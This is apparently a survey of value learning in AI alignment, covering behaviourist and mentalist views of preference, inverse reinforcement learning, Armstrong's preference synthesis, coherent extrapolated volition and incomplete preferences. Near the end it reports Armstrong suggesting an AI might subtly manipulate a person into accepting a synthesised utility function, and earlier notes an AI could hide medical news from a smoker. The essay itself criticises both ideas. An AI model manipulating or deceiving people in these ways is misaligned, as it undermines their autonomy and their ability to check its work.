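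A behaviourist can also account for the scorpion example, since de Font-Reaulx would presumably choose a room without a scorpion. The behaviourist holds that his preference is this hypothetical choice, while the mentalist holds that he would make the choice because of how he feels about scorpions.

### Inferring wants and beliefs together

Mentalists don't equate a preference with a choice. Ben chose a can of anchovies, for example, but he may have wanted tuna. De Font-Reaulx proposes handling such cases with a Bayesian theory of mind, a type of model that assigns probabilities to combinations of beliefs and desires and updates those probabilities when the person acts.

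Suppose an AI has watched Ben pick anchovies off his pizza, and it assigns a 1% chance that he wants anchovies today and a 60% chance that he wants tuna. Ben then takes anchovies at a shop. Suppose a shopper who wants one of the two takes the other by mistake one time in 50. The probability that Ben wants anchovies and takes them is 0.01 × 0.98, or about 0.010. The probability that he wants tuna and takes anchovies is 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012. If there are no other explanations, the chance that he made a mistake is about 55%. If the AI had known nothing about his tastes and had started with a 20% chance that he wanted anchovies, the chance of a mistake would be only 6%.

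A behaviourist can do the same calculation if they accept Thoma's point about describing options as the person sees them, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

### The case for treating preferences as real

Dietrich and List compare preferences with electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, only effects such as the trail it leaves in a cloud chamber. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories refer to them. Dietrich and List say that the best theories of how people make economic decisions contain things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. They conclude that if economics is a normal science, we should provisionally take these to be real as well, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

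They think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist may use no evidence except choices and still regard the choices as evidence of something else.

The difference matters when several explanations fit the same choices. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may have complicated preferences about apples in company, or may like big apples and follow a rule against taking the biggest. Dietrich and List argue that there is a fact about which explanation is right, even if we can't tell from the choices. The guest could tell us, for example, and the explanations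 may lead to different predictions in other situations. An AI that knew manners were the reason could work out that the guest would enjoy a large apple at home, but an AI that had only a list of the guest's preferences about apples at dinner could not.

The comparison with electrons is only as strong as the theories of choice behind it. Some psychologists explain choices by rules of thumb that involve no overall ranking of the options, and Dietrich and List themselves say that people may turn out not to maximise anything. They also expect a theory to match the mind only in outline. Preferences could therefore be real even if people don't have a number in their heads for each outcome.

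Daniel Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences are mental states of the kind his title describes. A preference is comparative because it ranks one thing above another, and subjective because it depends on how the person sees the options. It is total because it includes everything that influences her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. If Jill cares about how much she would enjoy each of two holidays and also about which one would please her uncle, a ranking by enjoyment alone is not her preference. Her total ranking need not be wise or well informed, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

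Hausman considers revealed preference theory untenable, partly because people need preferences about things they don't get to choose. A chess player, for instance, has to care which reply her opponent makes in order to pick her own move.

Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that preferences, as economists use the term, are not judgements of this kind and need no such definition. He reads Hausman as committed to the theory that people weigh all the relevant considerations. Hausman replies that nobody could do this for every possible option. He regards a complete and consistent ranking as an idealisation that comes close to the truth in limited settings, such as when a buyer has narrowed the choice to a few cars. V goes far beyond such settings, since it includes everything the person cares about.

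### What the person would judge

De Font-Reaulx doesn't need Ben to have ranked everything in advance, because V represents the judgements Ben would make. But the phrase "on encountering it" is vague enough that different readings can give different numbers.

Ben might judge an outcome when he imagines it or when he lives through it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* lists familiar disappointments, such as wanting something, getting it and finding it dull. The essay treats them as evidence that people have only a best guess about their own values, which they revise as they learn more. This suggests trusting the judgement made from experience. But experience can also change the person judging. Someone who dreads becoming addicted to a drug might love it once addicted. And a parent can care about what happens to her children after her death, which she can never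 judge from experience.

The person also has to know what she is encountering. In Soares's example of the friend in hiding, an operator who receives a cheerful but false report encounters the betrayal without recognising it and would judge that things had gone well.

Other beliefs matter too. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. De Font-Reaulx's proposed way of calculating V uses the person's own probabilities, so it would give smoking a high number. But if encountering the outcome includes finding out what smoking does, the number should be low.

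Judgements also vary with a person's state. Sotala cites research on rats, which normally dislike intensely salty tastes. Rats that are short of salt want it even before they have tasted it in that condition, and they like it when they do. A person walking home alone at night may find a familiar route threatening. People's starting points matter too. A salary of £40,000 may please someone who used to earn £30,000 and dismay someone who used to earn £50,000.

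One could stipulate that V contains the judgements Ben would make when calm, well informed and imagining the outcome vividly. This would make the definition clearer, but it requires deciding which of Ben's judgements should count, and we can't settle that through psychology alone. The decision hardly matters for many outcomes, such as a scorpion in the bedroom, which is bad under nearly any choice of judgements. But the value of a new career, a drug or a move abroad depends on which judgements we count, and these are cases where a person might most want advice.

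### Preferences as dispositions

Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, thinks a preference is a disposition, like the fragility of a vase, and rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. We don't need to know what makes the glass brittle to know that the vase will break if someone drops it. Similarly, Tony's preference for Pizza Vesuvio over Pizza Bella Napoli is a tendency to eat at Vesuvio, given certain beliefs. If he thinks Vesuvio is closed, he goes to Bella Napoli, just as someone with the opposite preference would. Guala argues that behaviourism fails because choices depend on beliefs in this way.

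Guala denies that mentalism follows, because different mechanisms can produce the same preference. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time he could have one, a gut feeling puts him off. The second time, he remembers the illness and decides against it. The third time, he avoids it out of habit. Guala says Tony has the same preference on all three occasions.

A car buyer who compares three cars two at a time, always taking the one that wins on at least two of comfort, speed and price, can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This cycle comes from a mental shortcut. A hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can form the same kind of cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. The committee's cycle comes from its voting rule rather than anyone's psychology, so changing how someone describes the candidates wouldn't help.

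Some philosophers would reply that anything that plays the role of a preference counts as a mental state, even in a committee. The disagreement is narrower for value learning, since Guala accepts that the mechanisms behind individual people's choices are mainly psychological. But his pepperoni example shows why an AI might need to know the mechanism. After learning that something else had made him ill, Tony might order pepperoni again if he had been avoiding it deliberately, but he might keep avoiding it if he had been doing so out of habit.

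### Reward and value

A person can choose something for what it leads to, even if it is unpleasant in itself. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning obscures this by equating reward, by which he means a basic evaluation of experience, with overall value.

In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having the flu counts as −10 for her and a sore arm as −0.5, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her, although the only direct effect she expects to feel is the sore arm. If she learned she was already immune, the value of being vaccinated would fall to −0.5.

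An algorithm might see Miriam choose a flu vaccine and infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. An AI that relied on this inference might keep arranging injections after she had become immune, and it would have no reason to warn her about a colleague with the flu. A utility function by itself doesn't prevent this error. It can rank being vaccinated above being unvaccinated, and being healthy above having the flu, but de Font-Reaulx points out that it can't represent that she wants to be vaccinated for the sake of her health. Knowing this would also help an AI predict her attitude to things she has never faced.

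His criticism is fair against an algorithm that leaves flu out of its model, but less so against IRL in general. The algorithms described earlier already distinguish the reward of a street from the value of where it leads, as when a cyclist turns left to reach the canal path. With a model in which vaccination prevents flu, they could attribute Miriam's choice to her dislike of flu. Seeing her get vaccinated once wouldn't show whether that explanation was right. It would be more informative to see whether she still wanted the vaccine after learning that she was immune.

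### Evidence that brains compute value

Dietrich and List don't think that mentalism depends on finding preferences in the brain. We can explain why a cat comes into the kitchen by saying that it wants food and believes the kitchen has some. This also lets us predict that the cat will go to the living room if it smells food there instead, which would be hopelessly difficult to work out from its individual nerve cells. De Font-Reaulx makes the stronger claim that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people calculate expected value in a basic common currency.

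Much of the evidence comes from monkeys that choose between different juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, researchers infer that it values a drop of grape three times as much as a drop of apple. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis recorded nerve cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys made such choices. The activity of some cells varied with the value of one of the offers, while that of others varied with the value of the chosen juice or with which juice was chosen. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that human brain imaging supports the finding, and that studies of brain damage link the region to choice.

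A cell's activity can track value without affecting the monkey's choices, so Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. A weak current increased the value of individual offers to the monkeys and shifted their choices in the predicted direction. A stronger current disrupted how the monkeys valued and compared offers, and made their choices more variable. In a further experiment, reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak stimulation interfered with the comparison of offers without changing their values.

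Padoa-Schioppa suggests in Washington University's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* that people probably use the same circuit to choose a career or a spouse. The juice experiments are good evidence that value signals help cause simple choices, but much weaker evidence for this broader claim.

### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains may not compute values in many of the choices that neuroscientists study. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item on a scale that applies to all kinds of goods. Value in this sense is closer to reward than to de Font-Reaulx's V, which includes everything the person expects the item to lead to.

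Their main doubt is about what the cells represent. In an early study, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than a fixed number for the reward. Activity in the region can also reflect attention or the identity of the reward, which are hard to separate from its value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the cells use a common scale, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together much as they respond to one offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had done this experiment.

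The stimulation studies show that the activity affects choices, which addresses one weakness in the evidence. They don't show that the cells use a common scale, because strengthening a signal that only marked one juice as better than the other would also bias the monkey towards that juice.

An agent can choose without giving each option an overall score. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents and consider the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. An agent can also learn directly which action to take. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning algorithm may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to take them. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

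People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options rewarded them more often and, separately, which of two other options penalised them less often. When they later had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one, even though the less rewarding one was clearly better. The less punishing option had been the right choice in its original pair, and that seems to have influenced them more than its value.

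Hayden and Niv accept that people can calculate values when necessary. They also draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that different ways of measuring a person's values give different results, and concluded that people construct their preferences when asked. De Font-Reaulx's definition could still hold, since V requires only that there be a fact about what the person would judge. But if the judgement depends on how someone asks the question, there may be no single number for V to contain.

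For value learning, the immediate problem would be IRL's behavioural model, which assumes that people tend to choose an option because it has a higher value to them. For the agent with four actions, IRL would wrongly infer that the third action is better than the fourth. From the choices in Palminteri's experiment, it might infer that people would rather risk a penalty than have a chance of a reward. An AI could make better predictions by learning the rules and habits that produce people's choices. To help people, it would also have to find out whether those rules and habits still served anything they cared about.

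### Values as feelings about concepts

Sotala proposes looking for a person's values in her feelings. He suggests that the brain forms concepts by grouping situations that have led to rewards. These concepts acquire affect, meaning a positive or negative feeling, and the person comes to value them for their own sake.

The feelings can spread to situations that might lead to the original one. Someone with a fear of snakes may refuse to visit the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest going. Sotala compares this to a reinforcement learning program, which passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it. He also cites a study in which high school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. This fits his proposal, but it could also be explained by students coming to feel good about whatever they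 already did.

Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, also uses felt affect to explain what desires are. Williams aims to make sense of comparing the strength of different people's desires, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities alone don't allow.

Under Sotala's proposal, an AI would first identify what a person finds rewarding, such as food or a sense of competence. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them to rank outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how much reward she would get from living with it. This raises the earlier problem of experiences that change the person judging them, since an AI might make almost anything rewarding by altering her brain. Sotala answers that the AI should also check whether its actions fit her existing values. It could then reject a future that she would enjoy once she was in it, based on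 how she feels about it now.

The proposal gives researchers something to measure besides choices, but Sotala acknowledges that it is incomplete and does not yet make new predictions. Wanting and liking involve different processes in the brain, and a person can want something without liking it. Sotala focuses on liking because it seems closer to what matters to people, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also cannot fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

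Sotala doesn't expect a person's feelings to produce a consistent ranking either. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She may go back and forth until one side feels right. He suggests that an AI could predict how she would resolve such conflicts, but settling one dilemma may weaken an intuition that bears on the next. The values she ends up with could therefore depend on the order in which she considers the dilemmas.

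## The view that a utility function must be built from partial preferences

If a person's values depend on the order in which she considers her dilemmas, she may have no complete ranking of outcomes for an AI to discover. Stuart Armstrong thinks people have no such ranking. In 2019, as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed constructing a utility function from the judgements people do make, and he explained the plan in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

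Armstrong describes human preferences as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers the last problem the hardest. Suppose an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat. A voter could see this as tyranny, which she should resist, or as bad government, which she should endure until the next election. She has never faced this situation, so she has no preference about it yet, and the one she forms may depend on what she hears first.

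Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects inconsistent preferences to drift. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse, until she notices that she is going in circles and stops. The dessert she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. He would rather settle such conflicts deliberately.

### From partial preferences to a utility function

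A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within a small mental model that leaves out almost everything else. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema may imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer going with the friend. Most other facts about the world could change without affecting that judgement.

Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he and Sören Mindermann had proved that we can't separate what people want from how irrationally they pursue it by behaviour alone. Statements can mislead too, but he points out that people who lie about their preferences generally know they are thinking something else. He accepts that equating preferences with these inner judgements is a decision that no observation requires.

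Researchers would also have to work out what a pattern of brain activity stands for. Armstrong would test each interpretation by its predictions. If someone claims that a pattern represents hunger, but it appears when people have sex and not when they are about to eat, the claim is wrong.

At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind. Armstrong fills in the rest with "one-step hypotheticals", which are questions about imagined situations. The answers the person would give are their basic preferences at that time. The questions are short because a long description could sway the person or create the preference it was meant to find. Answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight because familiar concepts may not apply there.

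The next step is to generalise. The cinema preference combines with others about films and friends into a broader judgement about what she likes to watch and with whom. A fear of muggers in a certain alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Some concepts don't generalise that far. For a preference for "natural" products, Armstrong suggests using what people associate with the word, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting.

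Each generalised preference then gets its own scale, on which the average outcome scores 0 and the best possible outcome scores 1. The AI multiplies each score by the preference's strength, or weight, and adds the results. Armstrong hopes this will turn most conflicts into compromises. An altruist with murderous urges, for instance, could do charity work and play violent video games.

Armstrong treats preferences about oneself, such as wanting to be an honourable friend, differently because he thinks they are more fragile. He suggests scoring an outcome mainly by whichever of these preferences it satisfies least. If one outcome scores 10 and 0 on two such preferences and another scores 4 on both, adding the scores ranks the first higher, but his method ranks the second higher.

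People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. Someone who wishes she were more generous would want the AI to give more weight to her generous impulses. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies this to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's preference for a cube in the right bin over one in the wrong bin has a weight of 20, and the same preference for eggs has a weight of 17. Combined with its preferences about objects on the floor, these give 10.46 points for putting a cube in the right bin and 8.60 for an egg.

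The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This moves each weight one point towards its counterpart, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. Repeating the calculation gives about 9.84 points for a cube and 9.22 for an egg. The robot still favours cubes because this meta-preference is too weak to remove the difference.

The calculation also absurdly ranked an egg at the start of the conveyor belt above an egg on the floor. The robot disliked seeing eggs move along the belt, but it had no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs elsewhere. Since no preference linked the two groups, the formula gave both an average of zero, which produced the ranking. The robot's second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, removed the problem. A real person might not have a meta-preference that happens to remove the absurdities from her utility function.

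### Two functions from the same judgements

The choice of combination rule can change what an AI does. Suppose Nora is deciding where to live. She prefers a village to a suburb because it is quieter (weight 3), the suburb to the city because the rent is lower (weight 6), and the city to the village because her friends live there (weight 1). Each judgement makes sense, but together they form a loop, so no utility function can agree with all three.

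One rule adds half of each weight to the preferred place and subtracts half from the other. The village scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the suburb 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the city 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. An AI that used this rule would find Nora a house in the suburb.

Another rule treats the weights as distances. It tries to put the village 3 points above the suburb, the suburb 6 above the city, and the city 1 above the village. But the gaps around a loop must add up to zero, and these add up to 10, so some or all of them have to shrink. The rule chooses the utilities that minimise

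Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − dᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the weight of a preference and dᵢ is the utility of the preferred place minus that of the other. Strong preferences therefore give up less. The suburb's lead over the city shrinks by 1.11, to 4.89, and the village's lead over the suburb shrinks by 2.22, to 0.78. The remaining 6.67 points come off Nora's weak preference for the city, which ends up 5.67 points below the village. The village is now the best of the three, and the AI would find her a house there.

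Nora's judgements are the same in both cases. Apart from a change of scale, the first rule subtracts 3.33 points from each of her preferences, while the second subtracts more from the weaker ones.

Armstrong began with the first rule and replaced it with the second. As he explains in *Toy model piece #5*, the first rule can rank B above A just because B beats many other outcomes, even if A beats B in the only direct comparison between them. This is a good reason to reject the first rule in general, but it doesn't help with Nora's decision, since each place wins one comparison and loses one.

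Jan Kirchner trained a neural network to find the utility function from simulated choices between pairs of items in an ordered list. The network gave each item a number, and training adjusted the numbers using the formula developers use to fit reward models to people's comparisons. The network learned the order almost perfectly within 20,000 training steps, and it still recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. Kirchner then introduced loops into the choices, so that no ranking could fit them all. The network still recovered a reasonable approximation of the original function, but the utilities around the loops were closer together.

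The formula squashes utilities together when preferences form a loop. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the best fit gives all three the same utility and each choice a probability of 50%. Kirchner suggests that people may confuse two outcomes because they value them about equally. This is plausible when a loop comes from careless answers, but Nora has a separate reason for each of her preferences. Giving the three places nearly equal utilities would wrongly suggest that she hardly cares where she lives.

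A reader told Kirchner about Hodge decomposition, a mathematical technique that splits comparisons into a part that a utility function can represent and a cyclic part, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An AI could use the cyclic part to decide what to ask Nora about.

### When a preference rests on a false belief

Armstrong doesn't preserve every judgement as it stands. Suppose someone wants to date a colleague because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. His procedure would record that she wants happiness and respect. If dating the colleague wouldn't bring her these, the AI would steer her away from it.

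The same approach applies to de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who values smoking only because he believes it hardly affects his health. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 to him and a serious illness −50, and he thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by 2 percentage points. His actual valuation of smoking is 5 − 0.02 × 50 = 4. If smoking really raises the risk by 30 percentage points, his informed valuation, based on the same desires, is 5 − 0.3 × 50 = −10.

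An AI that maximised the actual valuation would buy him cigarettes. If it scored outcomes by what he believed at the time, it would also have a reason to hide medical news from him. An AI that maximised the informed valuation might refuse to buy them, based on its estimate of what he would think if he knew more. Telling him the facts first seems better than either, because he could then reconsider or explain what the AI had missed.

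Sometimes the AI can't have such a conversation and has to choose. For the smoker as described, it works to correct his beliefs about risk and leave his desires alone. But information can change desires too. After visiting a cancer ward, he might value illness at −500, and it is hard to say whether the visit informed him or only frightened him.

Armstrong's procedure corrects factual mistakes but is meant to stay close to what the person already values. It would produce a cruel utility function for a cruel person, unless that person also had preferences against cruelty.

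### Idealised advisers

Some philosophers would correct more than a person's factual mistakes. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. In some theories the idealised person is an adviser, and what matters is what the adviser would want the actual person to do. For example, the smoker's informed self would not need a leaflet about lung disease, but might want the smoker to read one.

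*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar for all of humanity. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would repeat the prediction and build its utility function from the wishes that converged.

A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists the conditions in more detail. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The AI would act on their wishes only to the extent that most of them agreed. For instance, nearly everyone would presumably still object to being turned into paperclips.

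*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) interprets the proposal as error correction. It describes a table of how much people want various futures, in which the AI replaces every entry based on misinformation. This interpretation fits the smoker's case well, but it leaves out much of what Yudkowsky asked for. Someone who became more like the person she wished to be could change her goals without having been wrong about any fact.

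*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had obvious problems from the start, since people's values might not converge and nobody knew how to write the program. According to the LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live.

A single person's values might not converge either. Two copies of the voter with the autocratic leader could read the same articles in different orders, reach different conclusions about when to resist a government, and interpret later events accordingly. Each could end up with consistent and well-informed views that the other rejected.

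Armstrong gives a more extreme example in the Future of Life Institute interview. He imagines a version of himself that wants to be more compassionate and keeps creating more compassionate successors. They come to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally get rid of humanity because it can damage mountains. Each successor is what the one before wanted, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the result.

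Aiming for consistency wouldn't prevent this because, as Armstrong points out, someone with no preferences has perfectly consistent values. He therefore wants the final function to stay fairly close to the person's starting preferences. This would stop the compassionate successors, but it might also stop someone who grew up accepting slavery from rejecting it after long reflection.

Carlsmith doubts that an idealised self can provide an authoritative standard, and one of his worries is circularity. Someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, and a person can't ask her idealised self to decide before she knows which self that is. On the version of the view he favours, people can be mistaken about how to get what they value, as the smoker is, and they can choose how much authority to give various imagined selves. But he thinks people can't settle everything by predicting who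 they would become, because they also have to decide who to be.

*ProgressGym* (2024) includes algorithms meant to predict how values will change without simulating anyone's reflection. They extend past trends in answers to moral questions and train a model on the predicted answers, to keep an AI from locking in the values of its own time. If people's preference between two answers moved from −1 to +1 over one period, a straight line would put it at +3 in the next. But a trend can continue because of fashion or propaganda, so we would need a further reason to think that later values are better.

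### Why trust the result?

One of Armstrong's readers observed that once researchers have settled on the procedure and the model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the output against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

He has two main arguments for trusting the result anyway. The first is that disasters should be easy to recognise. Suppose an AI considered ending all meaningful human contact because relationships can be painful. Almost everyone has partial preferences against total loneliness, and if we can see this, a very intelligent AI can too. Another reader objected that an AI's intelligence is no reason to trust the procedure if the procedure is separate from the AI.

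Armstrong replied that designers would give the AI a definition of the ideal synthesis and acceptable ways of approximating it. The AI's intelligence would help it approximate the definition, but wouldn't show that the definition was right. He said that most of his agenda argued for the definition, and that it needed more research.

Second, he argues that the details shouldn't matter much. Suppose someone gives equal weight to people's total welfare and their average welfare. Changing this to a 45/55 split could make a powerful AI create a very different future, but Armstrong thinks both futures should be acceptable to her once the function includes all her other preferences. Similarly, Nora might be happy in either house. For larger decisions this remains a hope, and the robot's absurd preference for eggs on the conveyor belt shows that even simple judgements can combine badly.

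*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the plan relies on too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand before large models with more computing power did better without them. When a Future of Life Institute interviewer asked Armstrong about the same lesson, he said that researchers can check whether a program has recognised an image but have no correct utility function to compare a learned one with. He therefore wants to build in some protections by hand, such as a bias against oversimplifying a person's values.

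Another objection in the critique is that meta-preferences are unreliable, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI took them literally. This objection is harder to answer because meta-preferences in Armstrong's approach adjust many other judgements at once, so a careless remark about one's own values could do more damage than a careless remark about cinemas.

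Armstrong worries most about how people would respond. He expects most people to reject any account of their preferences that a computer gives them, mainly because a computer produced it. One remedy he mentions is to involve the person in building the function. He also suggested that if the function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less, and that it would be better to let them change the function and learn from the consequences. The reader has the stronger case, because an AI that is allowed to change people's preferences could make almost any function look right.

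People also want to keep learning morally, and Armstrong couldn't say how to allow for this without letting their values drift at random. He gave the approach a 10% chance, or slightly more, of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

By 2022 Armstrong had moved to Aligned AI, where he worked on how to extend concepts to new situations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he still denied that people's preferences are pieces of a single, well-defined utility function. He said that an AI could start from everyday preferences and fit them to meta-preferences, or do the reverse, and that only experiments would show which worked better. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, argues that an aligned AI must be able to extend goals safely beyond the situations in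 which it learned them.

Language models have since changed which parts of the agenda look difficult. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says that in 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI would ever understand human values. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer. A current model could probably understand Nora's reasons for liking each place, a task Armstrong had expected to require new methods for interpreting mental models. It could also ask her to choose between the village and the suburb with all three reasons in mind. Her answer would settle where to look for a house, but the AI would still need a rule for the many conflicts she never has time to consider.

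## The view that no single utility function can represent a person's values

Both of Armstrong's rules for combining Nora's judgements assign every place a number, so both rank the village against the suburb even if Nora can't. Value pluralists think the problem arises before anyone chooses a rule, because people care about many different things, such as freedom, comfort and friendship, and there isn't always a common scale for weighing them.

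*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI. The paper describes someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedoms. She may know exactly what is good and bad about each option and still be unable to say which is better overall.

They also argue that a preference gives an AI too little information, because it ranks two options without giving the reasons. The dinner guest's choice of apple, for example, didn't reveal the manners behind it. Researchers often overlook this distinction between preferences and the values behind them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

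### A choice between two careers

Suppose Leila can train as a nurse or join an orchestra as a cellist. She has thought about it for months and prefers neither. She might be indifferent, in which case a utility function could give both careers the same number.

Philosophers test this explanation by slightly improving one option. Suppose the hospital raises its offer by £500 a year. Leila prefers nursing with the raise to nursing without it, so if she had been indifferent between nursing and the orchestra, she should now prefer nursing. But she is as torn as before.

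Leila has no preference between nursing (N) and music (M), so a utility function would have to set u(N) = u(M). She also has no preference between nursing with the raise (N+) and music, so it would have to set u(N+) = u(M). Then u(N+) = u(N), but she prefers N+ to N, so no utility function can represent all three attitudes. Leila's preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

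The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang rejects the assumption, which she calls trichotomy, that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. In a student newspaper interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she accepts the assumption for lengths and weights but not for values, where she adds a fourth relation, parity. Two careers on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Other philosophers call such options incomparable. Either way, a single numerical scale cannot represent the relation.

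One objection is that Leila has a preference she hasn't discovered yet, which a month on a hospital ward might reveal. Chang's best-known answer is to compare the taste of a coffee with that of a tea. The person drinking them has all the evidence about how they taste to her, but she can still find neither tastier, and find that a slightly better coffee isn't tastier than the tea either. This is persuasive about drinks, but a career contains decades that Leila can't sample in advance, so ignorance plausibly still explains at least part of her difficulty.

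Another objection is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that Leila's careers are a borderline case. This would preserve trichotomy, but it would not give Leila a single utility function. Each way of making "better" precise would give a different function, and nothing about Leila would make any one of them correct.

### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because people who have to choose will pick an option even when they can't rank the options. The inability to rank them can come from uncertainty about the facts or from a gap in the person's values. Someone comparing two insurance policies may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or she may know the odds but be unsure how much risk she is willing to bear.

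In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked students in Maastricht to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. The other held a known mixture, which changed over 21 decisions from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Students won €15 if the ball was their chosen colour. In each decision they could pick an urn or tick a box marked "I am indifferent", which left the choice to a random device.

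A student with complete preferences should tick the box at most once. If she bets on red, each step makes the known urn worse and leaves the unknown urn unchanged, so the two can be equally good only once. But if she thinks the unknown urn's chance of red could be anywhere between 33% and 47%, she can't rank it against known chances of 35%, 40% or 45%, and she may tick the box three times.

Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48% ticked the box at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl left out 20 others who made plainly bad choices, such as passing up a certain win, but including them gave similar results.

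Cettolin and Riedl also tested whether the students were just careless when two bets were close. They replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and 90% of the participants ticked the box at most once. In another version, they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. If the student with the 33–47% range values money in proportion to the amount, she should now be unable to rank the urn against known chances from 45% to 60%. Participants did tick the box more often at 55% and 60% than before.

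The box might also attract people who like leaving things to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further test to distinguish this explanation from incomplete preferences. About half of the participants who had shown the puzzling pattern behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. *Difficult Decisions* reports a separate experiment in which choices that subjective expected utility couldn't explain were usually also incompatible with much more general models of complete preferences.

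These students may have known exactly how much they valued €15. Their uncertainty about the urn is compatible with a single utility function if a range of probabilities represents their beliefs.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to distinguish uncertain beliefs from uncertain tastes. They asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $9 if it was not a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 or $2. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know. An algorithm used the answers to choose a gamble for them in a different question and ignored every "don't know", so people had little reason to guess.

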